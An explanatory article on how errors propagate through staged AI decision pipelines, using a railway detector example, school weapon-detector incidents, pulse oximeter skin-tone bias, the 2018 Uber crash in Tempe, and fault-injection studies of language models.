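# How errors propagate through staged decision pipelines that use AI sensing and recommendations

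## What a staged decision pipeline is and how an error moves through it

A staged decision pipeline is a sequence of steps that leads from a measurement to an action by someone authorized to take it. In many pipelines, an AI system handles the early steps by processing a camera image, laser scan or sound recording and reporting what it detects. Later steps turn that report into a recommendation, show it to a person, send it to whoever can act, and record the outcome. Schools use these pipelines to look for weapons on security cameras, and hospitals use them to pick out scans that a doctor should read first. A self-driving car runs one many times a second, mostly with no person involved.

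Each step in the pipeline is called a stage and has an input, a task and an output. A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Errors cross handoffs easily because a stage often gets all its information about the world from the previous stage's output. By the time anyone notices an error, it may have started several handoffs earlier.

### The seven stages

In an invented example, a rail operator has mounted a camera over a stretch of track beside a footpath, and an AI system checks the video for people on the line. On a wet morning, the wind blows a dark tarpaulin onto the track between the rails. The alert that follows goes through seven stages.

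| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light from the track, through a wet lens | A video frame, blurred by rain |
| Interpretation | The frame | The label "person on track", with a confidence score of 0.81 |
| Recommendation | The label, the score and the camera's location | A proposal to stop trains on that line |
| Review | The proposal and a still image | An alert that a control-room operator has confirmed, corrected or cancelled |
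| Routing | The reviewed alert and a list of contacts | A message to the signaller |
| Action | The message | A red signal and a stationary train |
| Record | Times, images and decisions from all the other stages | A stored entry: "person on track, train stopped" |

Nobody was on the track. The wrong label crossed five handoffs and ended up in the file as a fact.

The signaller in this example holds the decision authority, which is the right to act on an alert or cancel it. Routing has to get both the alert and any correction to the signaller. If the operator recognises the tarpaulin two minutes later, the correction may have to go through a different channel from the alert.

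Real chains can differ from the table. Some organisations send the alert out first and review it afterwards. Recording usually runs alongside the other stages, and developers can use the recorded cases to train the next version of the detector. The division into seven stages is not standard either. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides part of a self-driving car's perception system into data acquisition, object detection and object localisation, with a camera and a laser scanner working in parallel so that one can make up for the other. All three stages would fit into the table's rows for sensing and interpretation.

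### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that engineers of dependable computers use to describe how problems move between components. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which means that someone has to decide where the chain of causes begins.

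A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. If the railway detector's developers trained it on no pictures of tarpaulins, the fault has no effect until a tarpaulin comes into view. Many errors never lead to a failure. Redundancy, planned or not, may stop them, or new data may overwrite the wrong value before anything depends on it. For example, a single blurred frame in a video stream usually causes no failure because the next frame replaces it a fraction of a second later.

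These terms are useful for a pipeline because they nest. When component B relies on component A, a failure of A is an external fault for B. For example, water on a camera lens is a fault, and the blurred image data inside the camera is an error. Once the camera outputs the frame, the camera has failed and the detector has a fault in its input. The detector computes a wrong label, which is an error, and outputs it, which is a failure. The wrong label is then a fault in the input to the recommendation software.

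Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can harm the system receiving it only if that system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows the harm. For example, a blurred frame does damage in a detector that has no check for blur. There are therefore usually two places to make a repair, and an inquiry that finds a dirty lens should also examine the detector.

A wrong answer is only one kind of failure. A correct alert that arrives after the train has passed is a timing failure. Two people who depend on the same service may also receive different information. For example, the control room's screen may show an alert as cancelled while the signaller's still shows it as live. Avižienis and colleagues call this an inconsistent failure. It is hard to notice because each screen makes sense by itself.

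### Primary and propagated errors

Pan and colleagues use "error" more loosely, to mean a wrong output of any module, and sort errors by origin. A stage makes a primary error by itself, even with correct input, and a propagated error because its input was already wrong. In their example, the detector makes a primary error when it misses an object in a sharp camera picture. If the picture is very noisy and the detector misses the object because of the noise, its error is propagated, and so is the localisation error that the miss then causes.

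Misses caused by a noisy picture are distinct in principle from misses the detector would have made anyway, but they look the same in a log, which doesn't label the cause. A noisy picture raises the chance of a miss without making it certain, so even a miss that follows a noisy picture may not have been caused by it. Pan and colleagues estimate the split with a statistical model. A more direct method is to give the stage a correct input and see whether the error goes away.

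*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, carried out an analysis that ended in a statistical comparison. Both did worse on that last stage in the full pipeline than when they received it as a separate task. When the researchers replaced everything upstream with correct results, both agents improved substantially. Codex returned to its separate-task level, within measurement noise, so its drop in performance had come entirely from upstream errors. Claude Code stayed below its own separate-task level, which points to a weakness in how it handled the stage as well as to bad inputs.

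Sometimes most downstream errors arise from correct inputs rather than from upstream mistakes. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review papers, was built by a pipeline that classifies reviews and groups the opinions in them before a later step adjudicates. Human annotators checked the pipeline on 50 papers. Wrong upstream outputs did lead to wrong adjudications, but entries with an upstream problem accounted for only 15.73% of the downstream errors (counted in words) along one path and 3.17% along the other.

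Wrong inputs can account for a small share of downstream errors even when propagation is strong. Suppose that 5 inputs in 100 are wrong and that half of those lead to an error downstream, while a tenth of the 95 correct inputs do. A wrong input is then five times as likely to lead to an error as a correct one, but wrong inputs produce only 2.5 of the 12 errors, about a fifth, because there are so few of them. That share would rise quickly on a day when heavy rain made more of the inputs wrong.

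### What a stage can do with a wrong input

A stage can correct a wrong input, pass it on, amplify it, or turn it into an error of another kind. On the railway:

- The operator looks at the still image, recognises a tarpaulin and cancels the alert.
- The routing software forwards the false alert to the signaller unchanged.
- Under a rule for suspected suicide attempts, the recommendation software turns one wrong label into a closure of both lines and an ambulance call.
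- The detector discards the blurred frame and outputs nothing, so that a bad picture becomes a missing one, and a person who really is on the track goes unreported.

Most of these behaviours have established names. In describing a notation for fault models, the Software Engineering Institute (2016) at Carnegie Mellon University calls a component an error source if the error begins there, an error path if the error passes through it, and an error sink if the error stops there. A path can change the type of the error, as when a component receives an out-of-range sensor value and sends no data in response. Gallina, Dimov and Punnekkat use nearly the same categories in *Fuzzy-enabled Failure Behaviour Analysis for Dependability Assessment of Networked Systems*, where a component may propagate, transform, generate or stop a failure.

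Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, add amplification, which is on neither list. They write that the components of products built on large language models can amplify, dampen or nullify one another's effects. In their invented example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service flags a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on what had been a moment of stress. The classifier's mistake is modest, and most of the harm comes from how the later components use its result.

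The same stage may behave differently from one day to the next. The Software Engineering Institute describes a component that handles bad data when fully operational but passes it on when running in a degraded state. Gallina and colleagues attach a degree of belief to each possible response. In their worked example, a receiver that gets an incomplete message behaves normally with a belief of 0.1, passes the incompleteness on with 0.6, and turns it into a late message with 0.75. These figures are illustrative, and in fuzzy logic they need not add up to one. A human reviewer's responses presumably also differ between the start and end of a night shift.

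Correcting an error can also make it harder to catch. A component may detect an out-of-range value and replace it with a calculated approximation that is itself wrong. The next stage is then less likely to catch the error because the new value is plausible.

### Why good components can make a bad chain

Suppose the vendor of the railway detector reports an accuracy of 98%, measured on the vendor's test images. If those images were sharp, the figure covers only primary errors and not the detector's performance on blurred frames. It also does not measure whether the operator catches the remaining mistakes or whether a cancellation reaches the signaller in time, and these may matter more to the passengers than another percentage point of accuracy.

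A component score may also measure the wrong property. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, put 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial services through three stages: a decision, an audit and an escalation step meant to recover from problems. One language model, GLM-5.2, ran all three. Each case went through once with clean evidence and three times with evidence that Rahman had compressed, partly removed or made contradictory. The damage lowered the success rate at every stage, but the outputs kept their correct format, if anything more often than with clean evidence, so an automatic format check would have let them through. Among well-formed outputs, the audit stage detected the damage every time, and the escalation stage never recovered from it. This was one model and one run, with the audit results coded from the model's own output,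 so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. They still show that a pipeline can reliably detect bad inputs without correcting any of them, though designers tend to treat detection and correction as one ability.

Every stage can also work as designed and the outcome still be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from what the system is meant to do, rather than from its written specification. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

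Mismatched assumptions at a single handoff can be enough to let an error through. The Software Engineering Institute describes an example, representative of a real occurrence in an aircraft, in which a navigation unit supplies airspeed to a flight management system. The designers had planned for the unit to fail by sending no data, but in a laboratory test an engineer found it sending corrupted airspeed values. The flight management system's specification covered missing data but not corrupted data.

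The railway case can go wrong in the same way even when no part is broken. The developers set the detector's threshold low because a person will check every alert. The operator is told to confirm when in doubt because the signaller makes the decision. The signaller's rulebook requires a stop on any confirmed alert because the control room has already checked it. Everyone does their job, but a tarpaulin still halts the morning service because each rule was written on the assumption that someone else would filter out the false alarms.

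In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) make the related claim that a group of agents can produce a wrong outcome even when each agent behaves as intended. They offer this as a perspective, without data of their own. Neumann and Singh conclude that auditing components in isolation overlooks how their effects combine, and that auditors should examine the combinations as well. Tests of single components are still necessary. Without separate scores for the last stage, for example, the neuroscience researchers could not have distinguished Codex's problem from Claude Code's.

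The effect of a sensing error depends largely on three later errors. In misreading, software or a reviewer draws the wrong conclusion from the sensor's output. In misrouting, an alert or its correction fails to reach the person with the authority to act on it, as happened with a weapon alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland in 2025. In poor recording, the decision record omits or misstates what happened, and the error either stays hidden or becomes an input to later decisions.

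## Errors at the sensor and what they hand to the next stage

Most later stages never receive the raw signal, so the sensor and the AI software that reads it act as a single source for those stages. That source can go wrong in seven ways.

| Error | What the next stage receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A report of something that is not there | In October 2025, a weapon detector at Kenwood High School in Maryland reported a gun where a student had a bag of crisps |
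| Miss | Nothing, or an all-clear | In January 2025, a weapon detector at Antioch High School in Nashville did not pick up the gun in a fatal shooting |
| Wrong category | A real object under the wrong name | In 2018, the software of an Uber test car labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian |
| Wrong value | A plausible but incorrect number | A fingertip device shows more than 94% blood oxygen for a patient whose true level is 92% or lower |
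| Late reading | A correct reading with too little time left to use it | The Uber car's radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before |
| Stale reading | An old reading that looks current | In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of a San Francisco bus while predicting the bus's movement from its front half, which had gone out of view |
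| No reading | A gap | Pan and colleagues randomly removed laser-scanner data in a driving simulator to study how errors spread |

The next stage can detect some of these errors from the output alone. If readings are due every second, the software will detect a gap. A timestamp reveals late and stale readings if it records when the sensor took them. A timestamp that records when the data was sent doesn't reveal a frozen camera picture, because the software may give each copy of the old picture a new time. False alarms, misses, wrong categories and wrong values usually look like correct output.

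Hardware failures divide in the same way. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes failures that crash a system from silent ones, such as a flipped bit in memory that corrupts a model's results. A crash, unlike a silent failure, would prompt someone to look for the fault. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a faulty processor that distorts the analysis of hospital scans.

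Any of the seven errors can change type at a handoff. For example, Pan and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's AI system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The system had assigned the wrong category, but this became a miss for the braking software because the road ahead appeared clear.

### The detection threshold

A detector usually scores how well the input matches what it is meant to detect, and software raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

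In the railway example, the tarpaulin scored 0.81. A threshold of 0.90 would have prevented that alert, but it would also suppress the alert for a person crouching in the rain who scores 0.84. A threshold of 0.82 would separate the two, but not reliably, because the scores are so close that their order could easily be reversed on another morning. Only a better detector or a clearer picture would move the scores further apart.

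The miss at Antioch and the false alarm at Kenwood both involved software from Omnilert. Changing the detection threshold to make one kind of error rarer would make the other more common. Some misses would occur at any threshold. School officials, for example, attributed the one at Antioch to the position of the cameras relative to the gunman.

The right alert threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising whenever the probability of a real weapon exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The developer who sets the threshold often doesn't know how harmful the errors will be, because the harm occurs at the end of the pipeline. A false alarm takes a few seconds of an operator's time if it only makes them glance at a picture, but it could lead to a death if it sends armed police to a teenager.

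### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector with a very low false-alarm rate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Suppose that software checks a school district's camera footage for weapons 1,000,000 times, and ten of those checks involve a real weapon. The software catches 90% of the real weapons and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless checks.

It therefore reports 9 of the weapons and misses 1. The 999,990 harmless events produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are correct, which gives a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of about 0.9%. The general formula is:

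positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of all events that involve a real weapon, here 1 in 100,000. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Change to the example | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
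| Detector catches every weapon | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 events involve a weapon, instead of 10 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The last row describes the original detector in a place where weapons are a thousand times as common. A vendor who tests it on images where weapons are that common can honestly report that 90% of alerts are correct, but a school that buys it will find that fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

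An alert is still informative, because it raises the probability of a real weapon from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. That is ample reason for someone to look at the picture before anyone acts on the alert.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. If the software counted every video frame, one camera at 30 frames per second would produce a million events in a little over nine hours. False alarms can also cluster. For example, one umbrella might set off forty alerts while its owner crosses a car park. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the vendor gives the unit, and a school could better estimate its workload from a rate per camera per day.

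### How a score becomes a fact

If an object scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.60, the software sends the same "weapon detected" message that it would send for an object that scored 0.99. The message leaves out the score, so the next stage can't tell how uncertain the detection was.

This limits what people and software can do later. An operator with six alerts waiting can't start with the strongest. The routing software can't use a low threshold for showing someone a picture and a high one for calling the police. If a second camera saw the same object clearly and gave it a score of 0.05, nobody can weigh that score against the first camera's. An auditor can't count how many alerts were borderline, because the messages are all identical.

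Passing on the score would help, but 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean a 62% chance. A score is calibrated if about 62% of the cases that receive 0.62 are real, and calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases. Suppose the developers calibrated the detector on images, half of which showed weapons. In the school district above, where the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the same score would mean a chance of about 1 in 61,000, assuming that weapons and harmless objects look the same in both places. An operator who read it as 62% would overestimate the chance by a factor of nearly 40,000. The next stage therefore needs both the score and a description of the mix of cases for which it was calibrated.

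Measurements lose their uncertainty in much the same way. A blood-oxygen monitor displays 95% with no margin of error, and a rule such as "seek help at 94% or lower" then reduces that reading to a yes-or-no answer, in this case "no".

### Pulse oximeters and a bias that the reading does not show

Random sensor errors scatter readings around the true value, so a later stage can reduce the error by averaging several readings. Systematic bias shifts readings in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. Someone has to compare the sensor with a more accurate one to find the bias, because it can't be detected from the readings alone.

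Researchers have measured the errors of one such sensor, the pulse oximeter, in detail. The device clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and uses the amount of light absorbed to estimate how much of the haemoglobin in the arteries is carrying oxygen. Laboratory analysis of blood from an artery gives a better measurement. An oximeter need not contain any AI, but some clinical AI models take its readings as input.

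In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They took 11,018 paired measurements from 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of using recorded ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

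That small shift had a large effect at the threshold. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Across the five models, the oximeters missed 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements with a true level of 92% or lower for dark skin, and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, by reading above 94%. False alarms became less common as skin tone darkened. In effect, the same threshold was less strict for patients with darker skin. A different threshold for them might not fully solve the problem, because their readings also tended to be worse at separating low from adequate oxygen.

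All five oximeter models overestimated low oxygen levels and underestimated high ones, so at high levels the upward shift in readings on darker skin could bring them closer to the truth. This helps explain why the industry's standard measure of accuracy, accuracy root mean square, didn't reveal the skin-tone bias. It combines bias and random scatter in one figure. Scatter dominated that figure, and Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in it by skin tone. The current international standard relies on this figure and requires readings from only 10 people, with no requirement about their skin tone.

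The study tested cheap home devices on very sick patients, whose poor circulation may have made the bias worse. Larger hospital studies also suggest this bias, though they use recorded race or ethnicity in place of skin tone. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* reports that, among patients hospitalized with COVID-19, 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients had at least one oximeter reading of 92% to 96% when their true oxygen saturation was below 88%.

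*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) rejects subtracting a fixed amount from readings for each racial group. The average overestimate in its data was 2.60 percentage points for Black patients and 1.71 for all patients, but the gap between groups widened as the reading fell. A fixed subtraction can't correct an error that changes with the oxygen level, and Martin and colleagues found that the error also varies between oximeter models.

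Checking a patient's oximeter reading once against a blood test is only a partial remedy, because the two can agree at first and later diverge. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of general wards in US veterans' hospitals, examined patients whose oximeter reading had recently agreed well with a blood test. That agreement gave some assurance that a later normal reading was not masking a true oxygen level below 88%, but it gave less assurance for Black patients than for White patients.

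### Whether the biased readings change treatment

A falsely normal blood oxygen reading could delay care by leading medical staff to make decisions that would be reasonable if the reading were right. Thomas Valley, a critical care specialist quoted in HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), describes an ambulance crew leaving a patient at home, an emergency doctor declining to admit one, and intensive care doctors withholding steroids from a COVID-19 patient who appears not to need oxygen.

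It is harder to show whether, and how often, pulse oximeter errors lead to worse treatment or outcomes. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covered 87,971 patients in five databases, linked low oxygen that the oximeter missed to higher mortality and later organ dysfunction, but sicker patients may be more likely to have both the missed low oxygen and the worse outcomes. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about whether the clinical effects differ by race or ethnicity. It found suggestive evidence that, among patients with undetected low oxygen, Black patients received poorer treatment than White patients.

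In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of oxygen measurements from other racial differences in care. Using records from two intensive care databases, they estimated how ventilation would change if a Black patient's oxygen measurements were what they would have been for a White patient, with other measurements unchanged. The effect on whether patients received invasive ventilation was minimal, but the effect on how long they stayed on it was more pronounced and varied in size between the databases.

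This result weakens the claim that biased oximeter readings strongly affect who is put on a ventilator, but it doesn't settle whether they affect treatment in general. The analysis used oxygen measurements from both the blood test and the oximeter, so its estimate doesn't completely isolate the oximeter's error. Doctors in intensive care can also check the blood test, while a patient using a fingertip oximeter at home has no second measurement.

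### The regulator's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed stricter testing in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft with non-binding recommendations that is marked "Not for implementation." Once final, it will replace guidance from 2013. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency's plans of 1 October 2026 list finalizing the draft as a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year.

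The draft recommends testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and sets limits on how much the bias may vary between them. Martin and colleagues think those limits may be too loose. The draft would accept a variation of 1.5 percentage points, which is at the upper end of what they measured and enough to produce large differences in misses.

Manufacturers have begun to publish results by skin tone. Philips (2026) announced a newly cleared sensor and said its accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin groups. That is encouraging, but Philips didn't report in the announcement what share of low oxygen levels the sensor missed in each group, the measure on which Martin and colleagues found the largest differences.

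### What clinical AI models do with the readings

A model that uses oximeter readings can inherit their bias. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested models that estimate arterial oxygen pressure from oximeter readings. The best of them, a neural network, had a typical error (root mean square) of 88.7 for Black patients and 84.6 for White patients. The gap is small, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the oximeter rather than from other differences between the patients. The network still did better for Black patients than the older formulas it was meant to improve on.

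AI can also be used to predict when the oximeter is wrong. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* describes a model that uses vital signs and other bedside information to flag patients whose reading is at least 3 percentage points too high. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.73 on the data used to develop it and 0.56 on data from another source. Even with a good deal of extra information, it could barely identify the bad readings in new patients.

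### Sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensor works well against these errors if the two sensors fail at different times. For example, if two cameras each miss 10% of the people on a railway line and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only 1% of the time.

Now suppose that heavy rain blinds both cameras 5% of the time, and that their remaining misses are independent. Each camera still misses 10% overall, but both miss together about 5.3% of the time. The second camera therefore roughly halves the misses, instead of reducing them tenfold as it would if all misses were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the proportion of misses with a shared cause largely determines how much an extra sensor helps. Replacing one camera with a laser scanner helps in darkness, but less in dense fog, which scatters laser light too.

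A second oximeter may not reveal the first one's error. All five models that Martin and colleagues tested read higher on darker skin, so a nurse who doubts a reading of 95% and tries another oximeter may well get 95% again, which would look like confirmation. A blood test is a much better check because it doesn't depend on light passing through the patient's skin.

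## How later software misreads a sensing error

A pipeline can fail even when a sensor detects an object early enough, because later software still has to work out what the object is, where it is going and how to respond. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car reported no sensor fault during the trip.

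The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

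### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Forecast of her path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the woman about 350 feet ahead; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | The laser scanner detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The car comes out of a bend |
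| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her is no longer possible; the software holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator looks up |
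| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The woman was crossing the road from left to right, but the software never predicted that she would cross. For more than four seconds, it predicted that she would stand still or travel up the road with the traffic. It registered an emergency only when she was already in the car's lane.

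### How a label became a forecast

Uber's software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The label determined the object's goal, meaning what an object of that kind usually does. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of following the lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to forecast its path.

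The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. But the label meant that the software had failed to identify the object, which was a reason to allow for more possible movements.

The software had a pedestrian category, but it didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict that such a person would cross, based on their observed speed and direction, if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. The correct label would therefore have helped only if it had lasted. The NTSB connects the software's failure to apply that label with the absence of a crosswalk, but also calls identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system. It does not explain why the software classified a person with a bicycle as a vehicle.

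The most damaging rule made the software stop using an object's earlier positions and treat it as new whenever its label changed. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had only a tenth of a second of history for the woman it had labelled a "bicycle". A person walking at an ordinary pace moves about 14 centimetres in that time. The software had been detecting her for about three seconds by then, long enough for her to walk some four metres sideways, and her earlier positions showed where she was going whatever her label was.

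The forecasting software also treated each label as certain, even when the labels kept switching. If an object's label changes from vehicle to "other" and back within a second, the label is probably unreliable. The car could have been programmed to slow down whenever this happened, without a better sensor.

Software that misclassifies a collision can also choose the wrong response to it. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the robotaxi's software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

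### A filter that delays true alarms

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. Uber had added the pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

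If the danger remained after the pause, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The rules therefore left the worst emergencies to the operator, and in this case the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing only the one-second pause would probably have changed little, because the software would have started the alert and the gradual slowdown one second earlier, while the operator was still looking down. The limit on how quickly braking could build up was also a serious obstacle. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left.

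A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking as hard as the rules then permitted, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted, it would have been between 20 and 25 mph, and pedestrians are far more likely to survive an impact at that speed.

Other filters against false alarms wait for repeated detections instead of pausing for a fixed time. Suppose that the railway detector from the earlier example takes ten pictures a second and raises an alert only after ten "person" labels in a row. If it labels a real person correctly in a share *p* of pictures, and its mistakes are independent, the average wait for *n* correct labels in a row is:

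average number of pictures = (1 − *p*ⁿ) ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *p*ⁿ)

A perfect detector would raise the alert after ten pictures, or one second. Because one wrong label resets the count, a detector that is right in 90% of pictures would need about 19 pictures on average, or 1.9 seconds. At 70%, the average wait would be about 115 pictures, or 11.5 seconds, in which a train travelling at 30 metres per second covers nearly 350 metres. In Tempe, a change of label wiped out the tracking history in much the same way.

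This filter removes brief false alarms but not lasting ones, so it would still let the tarpaulin through if the detector mislabelled it in every picture. The delay is longest for real people whom the detector recognises least reliably. Requiring seven "person" labels in the last ten pictures would reduce this delay because one missed label would no longer restart the wait.

### The safeguards that were missing

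The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit was not designed to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 cases, this would have slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have reduced the speed to below 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

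The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

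The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The probable cause statement doesn't mention any software rule, but in separate findings the NTSB criticised Uber's handling of the software's known limits and the rule against braking in unavoidable crashes.

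Uber had changed each of the rules described above by the time testing resumed in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking in unavoidable crashes and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

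NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes a simulation in which Uber itself ran the crash's sensor data through newer software. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked more than 4 seconds before it. The software contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much any one rule contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash.

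### Planted errors in AI recommendations

Uber's engineers could look up what their software would do with the label "other", but a large language model has to be tested to find out what it will do with a wrong blood-test result. Researchers do this by fault injection, deliberately putting an error into the input and observing the output.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one invented medical detail in each of 300 short patient cases and gave the cases to six models. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers elaborated on the invented detail. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average from 66% to 44%.

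In a similar test, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 by default adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A single added prompt reduced GPT-5's figure to 7.67%, which suggests that the model could often avoid building on the false detail but didn't do so unprompted. A hospital would also need to know how often the prompt made the model reject true findings. Both studies used invented details meant to mislead, so their percentages don't predict how often a model would build on an ordinary sensor error.

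Sensor errors often look more like the faults Kraishan (2026) tested in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Kraishan gave six models tasks that required them to call software tools, such as a file system or a travel-booking service. The tool returned an explicit error in some trials and a believable wrong answer in others, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the model treated the result as a problem |
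|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A believable wrong value | 58.8% |
| A result with no planted fault | 26.8% |

In the last row, which is the baseline, the models reported problems in about a quarter of trials even though Kraishan had planted none, partly because the tools produced some errors of their own. Compared with that baseline, an explicit error raised the reporting rate by 64.5 percentage points and a wrong value raised it by 32. A falsely normal oximeter reading would count as a wrong value.

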